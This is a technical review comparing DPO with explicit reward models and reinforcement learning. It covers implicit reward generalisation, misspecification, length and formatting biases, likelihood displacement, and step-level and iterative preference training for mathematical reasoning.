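$$\rho_{k,j}=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi(v_j\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\big\langle\pi(\cdot\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,v_{<j})\big\rangle$$

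The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's place, and the last measures how similar the two sets of next-token probabilities are. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens. For different tokens it can be negative, especially when each is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

Suppose, for example, that a model can answer a question with one word, "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", and is trained for one step on a pair in which "Yes" is chosen and "No" is rejected. The context is the same for all four words, so the similarity of representations scales all four reward changes equally, and the change in each word's reward is proportional to its value in the last column.

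| Word | Probability before the step | Coefficient with "Yes" | Coefficient with "No" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

"Sure" means the same as the chosen answer, "Yes", but its reward falls by exactly as much as that of "Nope". Each word has its own row in the final matrix, and the training step changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No", so the other words lose reward only because probabilities have to add up to one. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed representations and one-token training answers, the implicit reward's accuracy on words absent from training stays at 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank those words correctly if the network represents "Sure" like "Yes" and "Nope" like "No".

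With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. The representation after "Sure" probably resembles the one after "Yes", so the later words of an agreeing paraphrase interact most strongly with the chosen answer. If those words differ from those in the chosen answer, many of the interactions may be negative, and the paraphrase can lose more reward than a paraphrase of the rejected answer.

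This happened in an experiment on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers expressing agreement, which were always chosen, and four expressing disagreement, which were always rejected. Averaged over four small models, both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still did, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Training changed all the parameters, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed representations. But the training data contained only eight different answers, so training did little to make the models learn anything beyond their exact wording. An ordinary preference dataset has thousands of different answers, and the effect could be much weaker there.

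### Paraphrases, translations and mathematics

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. They used six models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each with three random seeds. To test rewording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. To test a change of subject, they used mathematics and code. They also ran the experiment with rewards trained on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. There they tested rewording with the mathematics section of another benchmark, RewardBench, and a change of subject with chat and code.

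| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics data | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The RewardMATH results fit the theory well. The implicit reward was almost perfect on solutions from its training dataset but close to chance on mathematical solutions from elsewhere. The explicit model was even more accurate on those other solutions than on the ones from the training dataset. However, the two mathematics datasets could differ in more than wording.

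The UltraFeedback results fit less well with the idea that the implicit reward depends more on exact words, since rewording the answers should then reduce its accuracy more. Its accuracy fell by 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit model. As a share of the accuracy above chance, the losses were similar, at about 30% and 35%. The explicit model was still more accurate after rewording, but by a smaller margin. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out answers are already worded differently from the training answers, so the gap on ordinary test pairs is also a sign of reliance on tokens. This may be right, but the same gap would appear if the implicit reward were worse at learning from UltraFeedback for some other reason. Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data after choosing training settings separately for the two methods, with two passes through the data for DPO and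 one for the explicit model.

After training on chat, implicit rewards beat explicit rewards by almost 10 points on mathematics and code, which is evidence against the view that implicit rewards generalise worse. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that correct and incorrect solutions in the test sets differed in length, which could affect an implicit reward because it is a sum over tokens. Comparing solutions of equal length would help settle this. After training on mathematics, the two kinds of reward performed similarly on chat and code, but both were near chance.

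Lin and colleagues did not test code or reasoning, so their results don't conflict with this one. Together, the experiments suggest that explicit rewards work better when the new data resembles the training data in subject, and that neither kind is generally better when the subject changes.

Relying on tokens is also only one way to rely on surface features. It could make DPO more likely to learn phrases often used by whichever model wrote the chosen answers, because those phrases repeat the same tokens. But a reward that changes little when an answer is paraphrased may still favour long answers or headings.

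### When the model cannot express the true reward

Even with unlimited data, DPO recovers the right scores only if the language model can express them. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (ICLR 2026), Aditya Gopalan and colleagues study what happens when it can't. A language model has far more possible answers than weights, so its implicit rewards can represent only some sets of scores. If the right scores aren't among them, DPO finds whichever of those sets best predicts the labels, and pairs that appear more often in the data have more influence on the result.

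The earlier case in which DPO made the best of three answers the least likely shows how the compromise can go wrong. Call the answers A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so B is best. The model has a single adjustable weight θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. θ starts at 0, so the answers are equally likely at first. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0, apart from a shared constant.

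Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. A's true reward is 1 point higher than C's, so A wins 73% of the time. DPO can match this rate by setting βθ close to 1, but that also gives B an implicit reward of about −1. With β at 10, θ is about 0.1, which raises the probability of A from 33% to 37% and lowers that of B to 30%. The average true reward falls from 1 to about 0.97, even though every label came from the true rewards. If most pairs had compared A with B, θ would have become negative and B would have become the most likely answer.

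Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would also have made θ negative. It weights each answer by how often the model writes it, not by how often it appears in the preference pairs, and writing B instead of A increases the reward. With β at 10, the probability of B rises to about 35%.

This comparison assumes that the explicit reward model has learned the true rewards. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, the data contains little information about B, and an explicit reward model fitted to a limited sample could estimate B's reward badly. The example therefore shows an advantage of an accurate reward model, but not that developers will get one from the same data.

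Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer. These numbers help fit the labels during training but are not part of the finished model. Without restrictions, they could fit all the labels and leave the model with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore penalises any pattern in them that overlaps with reward changes the model could produce by adjusting its weights.

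In the example, the extra number has to be the same for A and B, because changing θ raises one of those answers and lowers the other. Setting it to 1.5 for both and 0 for C, with βθ at −0.5, reproduces all three true rewards: −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for A, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for B, and 0 for C. This makes B the most likely answer however often each pair appears, provided the comparisons connect all three answers. The general proof requires a large β, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

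In tests on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO usually did better than DPO and two of its variants. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These scores are for answers that the model wrote, so the benefit extended beyond ranking. Some of the gain from UltraFeedback may come from giving answers in a form that the test accepts, since general chat data is unlikely to have taught the model so much about law or chemistry.

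AuxDPO is meant to imitate reinforcement learning, but the main experiments do not compare the two. They also do not measure reliance on length or formatting. It is also unclear how often the trade-off in the three-answer example occurs in language models. A model with fewer weights than possible answers cannot express every reward, but if it has far more weights than training pairs, it may still be able to fit all of its pairs. It would then not have to fit the rare comparisons worse in order to fit the common ones.

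### Explicit reward models and length

The theory of surface weights also applies to explicit reward models. Their loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(u^{\top}\Delta h)$, where $\Delta h$ is the difference between the hidden representations of the two answers. This is the same logistic regression as before with different features, so $u$ can put weight on length under the same conditions.

Moya and colleagues wrote their proofs for DPO, but in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* they claim the results for reinforcement learning from human feedback too. Extending the results to the reward-model stage is straightforward because the loss has the same form, but the proofs don't cover the reinforcement learning that follows. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that when the explicit reward and DPO's implicit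 reward are both linear in the same features of a whole answer, they have the same best weights and need the same amount of data, so a separate reward model cannot help in that setting.

Experiments also find surface preferences in explicit reward models. Moya and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2024) for the finding that preference-trained models, including those trained by reinforcement learning, favour longer answers regardless of quality. The explicit reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested strongly favoured bold type, so using a separate reward model does not prevent such a bias. Corrected measurements by Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias is smaller than previously thought.

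Reinforcement learning can then magnify even a slight preference for length. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$, which helped to explain why DPO doubled the length of answers, comes from the reinforcement-learning objective, so it applies equally to an explicit reward. But an explicit reward model scores the whole answer at once instead of adding up small changes across tokens, so extra tokens do not by themselves raise the score. Reinforcement learning therefore avoids one of the two routes to longer answers described earlier. It still needs length control, which Gopalan and colleagues list among the engineering work that reinforcement learning from human feedback requires.

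### Which method writes better answers?

Shi and colleagues first compare the language models that the two methods produce assuming unlimited data and perfect training, so that only the limits of the models matter. Each result depends on whether the reward model can express the true reward and whether the language model can express the best way of answering.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
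|---|---|---|
| **Language model can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either may be better |

If only the reward model is inadequate, reinforcement learning passes its mistakes on to the language model, while DPO avoids them by learning directly from the labels. If only the language model is inadequate, the reward model's scores are correct, and reinforcement learning can use them to look for the best compromise the language model is capable of. DPO looks for the best prediction of the labels, which may be a worse compromise, as in the three-answer example. Online DPO, in which the model writes the answers for new pairs during training, does not always close this gap. If the two models are limited in exactly the same way, reinforcement learning and ordinary DPO do equally well, and online DPO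 can beat both.

Shi and colleagues think the language model is more likely to be the inadequate one, because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a language model generates the first token before the rest exists, so it must learn how well each opening is likely to turn out. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one 0, and the reference model would go on to a correct answer 60% of the time after one opening and 20% after another. With β at 1, the ideal model's value for the first opening is $\log(0.6e+0.4)$, or 0.71, and its value for the second is 0.30. The explicit reward model only needs to recognise the correct answer, whereas the language model also has to learn values like these for every partial answer.

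DPO can need more data than a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token. With $n$ training pairs, an explicit reward model can use this to reduce its error to roughly $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds about $d^2$, because the value of each first token depends on many features even though the reward does not. With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, achieving this requires an estimator that limits how many features can have any weight, and the second token's weights have to be known in advance. With the more practical estimator they consider, the guaranteed error is no lower than DPO's when $n$ exceeds about $d^2$. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator, so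 the proof shows that a gap is possible, but not how large it is in practice.

Shi and colleagues' experiments use ordinary training, with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and safety preferences. Another GPT-2 model supplied the "true" reward, so they could score the results exactly. When they reduced the training set from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, explicit reward models ranked answers better than implicit ones.

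They also compared the answers written after reinforcement learning and after online DPO. They weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. Reinforcement learning did better when it had the true reward and the language model was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the language model was weak too. This matches the theory, but the design of both tests nearly guaranteed the result. Giving reinforcement learning the true reward removes its main source of error. In the other test, online DPO as they define it got labels based on the true reward for its new answers, while reinforcement learning relied on the weak reward model.

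Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in larger studies by other groups. They report that Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning could beat DPO on Tülu 2 models when the reward model was good. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over reinforcement learning in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 and trained for only three passes through the data. These explanations are plausible, but the theory fits either result unless someone measures the reward model's quality separately.

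Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence that better ranking can lead to better writing. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then trained it for two more rounds on its own new answers, ranked by either the implicit reward from the first DPO run or an explicit reward model trained on the same data. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the first DPO run. The two further rounds raised it to 11.1% with the implicit reward and 13.9% with the explicit one.

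Adjusting for length makes it less likely that the explicit reward did better just by encouraging longer answers, though a preference for certain formatting could still have helped. The gain came from using a separate reward model to label new pairs. Both versions used DPO to train the language model, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces better answers than DPO.

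## Does preference training on worked solutions teach reasoning?

Mathematics gives a cleaner test of DPO than chat, because a program can check the final answer regardless of the solution's length or use of bold type. But a single label still covers the whole of a long worked solution. Suppose the chosen solution to an algebra problem has twelve valid steps, and the rejected one has fifteen steps with a sign error in the ninth. They probably also differ in layout and in stock phrases such as "let me double-check". As in the ten-nat example, DPO can lower the loss through any of these differences. It also pushes down the probability of the eight valid steps before the sign error.

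Labelling solutions by their final answers removes the annotator's taste from the label, but correct and incorrect solutions can still differ in their surface features.

### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from such pairs by varying which answers were correct. They used Nemotron-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, to generate solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. They arranged these into four sets of pairs: correct answers chosen over incorrect ones, incorrect over correct, correct over correct, and incorrect over incorrect. They then trained Nemotron-8B, a larger related model, on each set with DPO.

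Before this training, Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1% on seven mathematics tests. All four sets raised the average, to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the set that taught the model to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones. The set that preferred correct answers to incorrect ones raised it most, and the set that preferred some incorrect answers to others raised it least. On two tests of science and other subjects, the model scored about 57.2% when the rejected answers were incorrect and 56.7%, no better than before training, when they were correct.

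Lee and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the final answer contributes to the gains without dominating them, and that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the reasoning. The first claim fits the scores, but the second is hard to infer from this experiment. Early in training, DPO moves the weights in proportion to μ, the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers, and swapping the labels reverses μ. If correct solutions tend to be more coherent, training on pairs that favour them pushes the model toward coherence, while swapping the labels pushes it away, so coherence can't explain why both training runs helped. The same applies to brevity, headings and any other feature of style.

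Some of the gains may come from how they were measured. If each sampled answer were an independent draw, the standard error of an average over these seven tests would be about 0.7 points (the true figure is probably somewhat lower, since a model answers many problems the same way every time). All four results also share one baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance would make all four look like improvements. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which favours the trained models. They do not report how they chose the preferred answer when both answers were right or both were wrong. If they chose at random, μ would be close to zero and the model would have learned little from those two sets.

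### Larger gaps between the generators

The other experiments by Lee and colleagues are more informative. A small reasoning model, s1-3B, wrote every rejected solution, a more capable model wrote every chosen one, and no one checked the answers.

The first pairing used chosen solutions from s1-7B, which solves 18.5% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Nemotron-8B, the model being trained, solves 61.0%. DPO on these pairs still improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics about as much as DPO on pairs of verified correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate s1-7B's solutions made it worse, while training it to imitate DeepSeek-R1's made it better. The delta learning hypothesis therefore seems to hold for a reasoning model too.

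Lee and colleagues then replaced s1-7B with increasingly strong models, up to Nemotron-49B. Scores on mathematics hardly changed, but scores on science and code rose with the strength of the chosen model, although every training problem was mathematical. An LLM judge also rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities: use of the facts given, overall strategy, whether each step follows from the last ("step coherence"), accuracy of calculation, and freedom from digression. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened on all five. For step coherence, it grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

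They attribute the better scores on science and code to the wider gap in quality. That may be right, but there are only six pairings, and anything else that changes with a model's strength would follow the same trend. The step-coherence gap had also nearly stopped growing by the time it reached 2.01, with Nemotron-8B writing the chosen solutions.

In the last experiment, Lee and colleagues ranked 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B solutions by the gap in each quality and trained only on the pairs with the largest gaps. With 1,000 pairs, scores rose by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics tests and 2.3 on the harder ones. With 5,000 pairs, the score on the harder tests was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently. However, 87% of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gaps in step coherence were also among the 1,000 with the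 largest gaps in strategy, so the experiment gives little evidence about which quality matters. They also report no results for a random selection of the same size, so 1,000 random pairs might have done nearly as well.

### Style or reasoning?

These results could mean that the model learned style. The chosen and rejected solutions came from different models, Lee and colleagues did not equalise their length or layout, and the judge's coherence ratings may partly reflect tidy presentation. The earlier work on formatting classifiers showed that two generators can differ so consistently that a few markers are enough to identify every chosen response.

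The other interpretation is that the model learned qualities of reasoning that the final answer doesn't capture. The gains on code are the best evidence for this, because headings don't make a program pass its tests, and a mathematical writing style probably wouldn't either.

Some habits fall between surface features and reasoning. A model scores higher if it finishes before it runs out of space and puts its answer where the marking program expects it, but neither requires better mathematics. "Let me double-check" is a surface feature if no check follows, but a model that writes the phrase may go on to do the check, so learning a stock phrase can lead to learning the behaviour. The results with different generators seem more likely than not to involve something beyond appearance, while the experiment with four combinations of right and wrong answers provides little evidence either way. Rewriting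 both solutions in each pair to a common length and format before training would help to separate the effects of appearance from those of reasoning.

### Planting the correlation

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted a surface feature in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, trained three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on ordinary data. In one mathematics set, for example, the chosen solutions contained particular words that the rejected ones lacked. In another, all the correct answers were between 1 and 5. The table gives the three models' average accuracy in per cent. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

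| Task and planted feature | SFT, 10% | SFT, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: particular words | 55.1 | 56.7 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Questions on a document: particular words | 46.6 | 46.9 | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| Questions on a document: a date | 39.9 | 42.3 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| Questions on a document: answer late in the text | 43.9 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
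| Questions on a document: always "no answer" | 46.5 | 10.8 | 30.9 | 28.4 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO is relatively robust in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning is stronger where the model has to use a long context. The absolute scores mostly support this, but the changes from 10% to 90% do not. Supervised fine-tuning didn't get worse in mathematics either, and its scores on documents collapsed while DPO's did not.

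DPO's scores on documents are suspiciously steady. At the lower level of contamination, they lie between 30.5% and 31.1% for every planted feature, and three of the four change by less than a point at the higher level. One explanation is that DPO barely changed the models, and so appears robust only because they learned little. Shuieh and colleagues gave it one pass through the data, against three for supervised fine-tuning, and a learning rate about a seventh as high. The models' scores before training would settle the question, but they don't report them.

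Accuracy is also an indirect measure of what the models learned. Putting the word "number" in every solution would not lower a model's accuracy, so the first row of the table is compatible with DPO having learned the planted feature completely. Counting the word in the models' answers would have been a better test. The second row is stronger evidence, because habitually answering between 1 and 5 would lower accuracy.

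### When the chosen solution becomes less probable

A model can also fail to learn from a worked solution without picking up any surface feature. Suppose a problem says that Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The chosen and rejected solutions begin the same way, but the chosen one says that half of 48 is 24, while the rejected one says it is 26. Both then add April's sales and state a total in the same words.

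The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall without the chosen solution becoming more probable. If the chosen solution loses 3 nats and the rejected one loses 13, the margin with β at 0.1 is 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as in the earlier example where the chosen answer gained 5 nats. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and they call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

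Pairs like Natalia's look especially prone to it. The text before the error is identical in both solutions, so it cancels from the margin and gives no training signal. After the error, DPO raises the probability of nearly the same words in one solution and lowers it in the other. Because the model represents the two contexts similarly, these updates largely offset each other. The remaining upward effect on the chosen solution is weak, and other effects of the training step can outweigh it. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) credits Pal and colleagues (2024) with observing that DPO struggles when the two answers are nearly identical.

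Feng and colleagues offer their own explanation for why the chosen answer's probability can fall. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability ratio, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and find that the slope for the chosen answer divided by the slope for the rejected one is $x_2/x_1$ in size, where $x_1$ is the chosen answer's ratio and $x_2$ the rejected answer's. Once the chosen answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected answer. But this imbalance disappears when the slopes are measured in log-probability, where they are always equal and opposite. The slope for the chosen answer also always pushes its probability up, so the argument can't explain why it would fall.

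Razin and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on how one training step changes the model's hidden representation. Their simplest experiment shows the effect with single words. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on one prompt at a time, with "No" chosen over "Never". Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of that lost probability went to "Yes".

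Suppose, for example, that the model places words on a single scale of negation, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. If "No" is the chosen word and "Never" the rejected one, the training step moves the hidden representation in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. Multiplying this by each word's position gives the change in its score, which is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The score for "No" has risen relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but only because the model has moved towards "Yes". Another part of the step adjusts the entries for "No" and "Never" in favour of "No", so the score for "No" falls only when the first part is larger.

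For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden representations along the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the same sum along the rejected one. The score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The score is close to zero for two nearly identical solutions and strongly negative for answers of similar length that the model represents very differently. In tests on general chat data, DPO lowered the chosen answers' probabilities most on the pairs with the highest scores and raised them on the pairs with the lowest. Pal and colleagues had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other as the warning sign, but it did not predict displacement in these tests. Few chat pairs are as similar as the Natalia pair, though, so this doesn't refute their proposal for mathematics.

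Displacement can do damage. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In most of the pairs both answers were refusals, but training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. They also note that DPO has often improved benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement is usually benign. Displacement is also less worrying in mathematics because a correct solution can be worded in many ways, each with a tiny probability. One wording can therefore lose 3 nats while correct solutions as a whole become more likely.

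Later studies confirm that the effect extends beyond the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probability of chosen answers also falls on test data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step also raises the probability of answers similar to the chosen one and leaves unrelated answers almost unchanged. By the same logic, lowering the probability of a rejected answer would also lower that of a chosen answer that resembles it.

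Displacement can happen on the training prompts themselves, even when the model ranks every pair correctly and for the right reason. By contrast, a model that has learned to favour a surface feature such as headings does well until it is given pairs in which headings no longer accompany quality. A developer can detect displacement by logging the chosen answers' probabilities during training, but this log would not reveal a preference for headings.

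The two failures also call for different data. A pair that differs in a single step is ideal for avoiding surface features, because both solutions have the same layout, length and phrasing, but it is also the kind most likely to cause displacement. Using more distinct answers, as Razin and colleagues recommend, reduces displacement but leaves more surface differences for the model to learn. Filtering pairs by score can also introduce a length bias. Most of the hidden representations Razin and colleagues examined had positive inner products, so the score tended to be high when the rejected answer was longer. Discarding high-scoring pairs would therefore leave data in which the chosen answers were longer, so they adjusted the score for length before using it as a filter.

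### Comparing single steps

Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) keeps the DPO loss but changes the preference pairs. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as finding the first wrong step in a failed solution and treating everything before it as part of the prompt. The chosen answer is a correct next step, and the rejected answer is the wrong one. For the fifteen-step solution above, the prompt would contain the problem and the eight valid steps, so training would no longer lower the probability of those steps.

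This also removes most of the surface features of a whole solution, such as headings and overall length, because the two steps share everything that precedes them. The wording of the steps can still distinguish them, for instance if a stronger model wrote the correct ones.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods with their own on four models that had already had supervised fine-tuning in mathematics. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

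| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Step-DPO gained about a point on three models and lost nearly a point on the fourth. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, it gained between 0.1 and 1.9 points. On two harder sets from other sources, it lowered the score in five of eight cases. Xu and colleagues got these figures, partly from the models Lai and colleagues had released. Lai and colleagues had reported larger improvements.

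DPO on whole solutions did much worse, lowering Qwen2-7B's GSM8K score from 88.3% to 27.3%. Severe displacement could produce such a drop, but Xu and colleagues do not report what happened to the chosen solutions' probabilities. Whole-answer DPO raised Olmo 3's mathematics scores, so such a collapse is not inevitable. Xu and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned DPO carefully.

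Their method uses every step of both solutions. A separate model scores each step, and training gives more weight to high-scoring steps in the chosen solution and low-scoring steps in the rejected one. To train the scorer, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step by whether the solution's final answer was right. This mislabels valid steps in failed solutions, but valid steps should appear more often in solutions that succeed.

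The weights in each solution add up to one, so equal weights would divide each solution's gradient by its number of steps, much as length-normalised losses divide by the number of tokens. Xu and colleagues write instead that equal weights reduce the method to ordinary DPO. With their settings, the largest weight in a solution can be at most 1.65 times the smallest. Some of the advantage over ordinary DPO may therefore come from averaging over steps rather than from identifying good steps. But they found that accuracy was highest at an intermediate degree of weighting, so the step scores probably contribute something.

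Step-level training needs a source of step labels. Step-DPO used GPT-4 to find the errors. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several later methods that use search or a trained scorer instead, and *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels steps by sampling at least eight continuations and checking the answers they lead to. *GPO* (2025) provides some theory for labels of this kind. If the better step is the one that improves the expected outcome more, step-level DPO amounts, under idealised conditions, to imitating the reference model's steps with extra weight on the good ones.

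### Adding a likelihood term

A more direct response to displacement is to reward the model for keeping the chosen solution probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The new likelihood term is the ordinary loss for imitating text, averaged over the chosen solution's tokens. At first its pull is weaker than DPO's. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, as in their GSM8K experiment, and a margin of zero, the DPO loss pulls the chosen solution's log-probability upwards with a strength of 0.05. For a solution of 200 tokens, the likelihood term adds 1/200, or 0.005. DPO's pull weakens as the margin grows, but the likelihood term's does not. The two pulls are about equal at a margin of 3, and at a margin of 5 the likelihood term's is seven times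 as strong. The likelihood term therefore matters most late in training, when the DPO loss has little remaining effect on the pair.

Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. They did much the same for MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table compares one round of training on the same problems.

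| Test | Before | Imitating chosen solutions | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable under ordinary DPO and more probable with the extra term. But displacement does not explain all the results. Ordinary DPO improved the GSM8K score by 6 points despite the drop in probability, and it did not improve the MATH score even though the chosen solutions became slightly more probable there. Imitation alone produced most of the gain on MATH. The comparison with wrong solutions added less than a point, compared with 8 points on GSM8K.

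Pang and colleagues repeated the process, with the newly trained model writing fresh solutions each time. Accuracy reached 81.6% on GSM8K after four rounds and 20.8% on MATH after three. A second round helped more than doubling the number of pairs in the first, giving 78.0% on GSM8K compared with 74.8%.

One model wrote both solutions in nearly every pair, so it could not have learned the habits of a stronger generator. These results are therefore better evidence of improved reasoning than results from pairs with two generators. Part of the gain could still come from learning to give the final answer in the required form, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gain on GSM8K, where the related base model scored only 56.8% even after seeing eight worked examples.

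The extra term does not address surface features, because it raises the probability of every token in the chosen solution, including stock phrases. It is also not always the best protection against displacement. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with refusals, it prevented the fall in the refusal rate, but filtering out the most similar pairs raised the rate further. Pang and colleagues caution that the term may be unnecessary when other models write the pairs. The term has nonetheless become an ordinary setting in TRL, a widely used training library, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows.

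### DPO beside reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers uses the same information as Pang and colleagues' pairs. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Every step in a solution is still rewarded or penalised according to the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success. The difference is that the solutions always come from the current model.

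This should limit the growth of surface features. Suppose correct solutions happen to have more headings. Training will reward headings at first, but once the model puts them in every solution, right or wrong, they no longer predict success and are no longer rewarded. Training on a fixed set of pairs keeps rewarding them, which is how DPO could drive one model to 81 section headings per answer.

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives a related reason for preferring reinforcement learning, which is that DPO cannot explore beyond its preference data. This is true when the preference pairs are fixed, but less true of iterative DPO, where the model supplies new solutions in each round. Pang and colleagues used iterative DPO, and *LegalDrill* (2026) describes it as a current way to improve reasoning. Its remaining difference from reinforcement learning is largely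 how often the data is refreshed.

The open recipes from 2025 and 2026 described earlier use both DPO and reinforcement learning, usually with DPO first. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model did better with DPO before reinforcement learning than without DPO.

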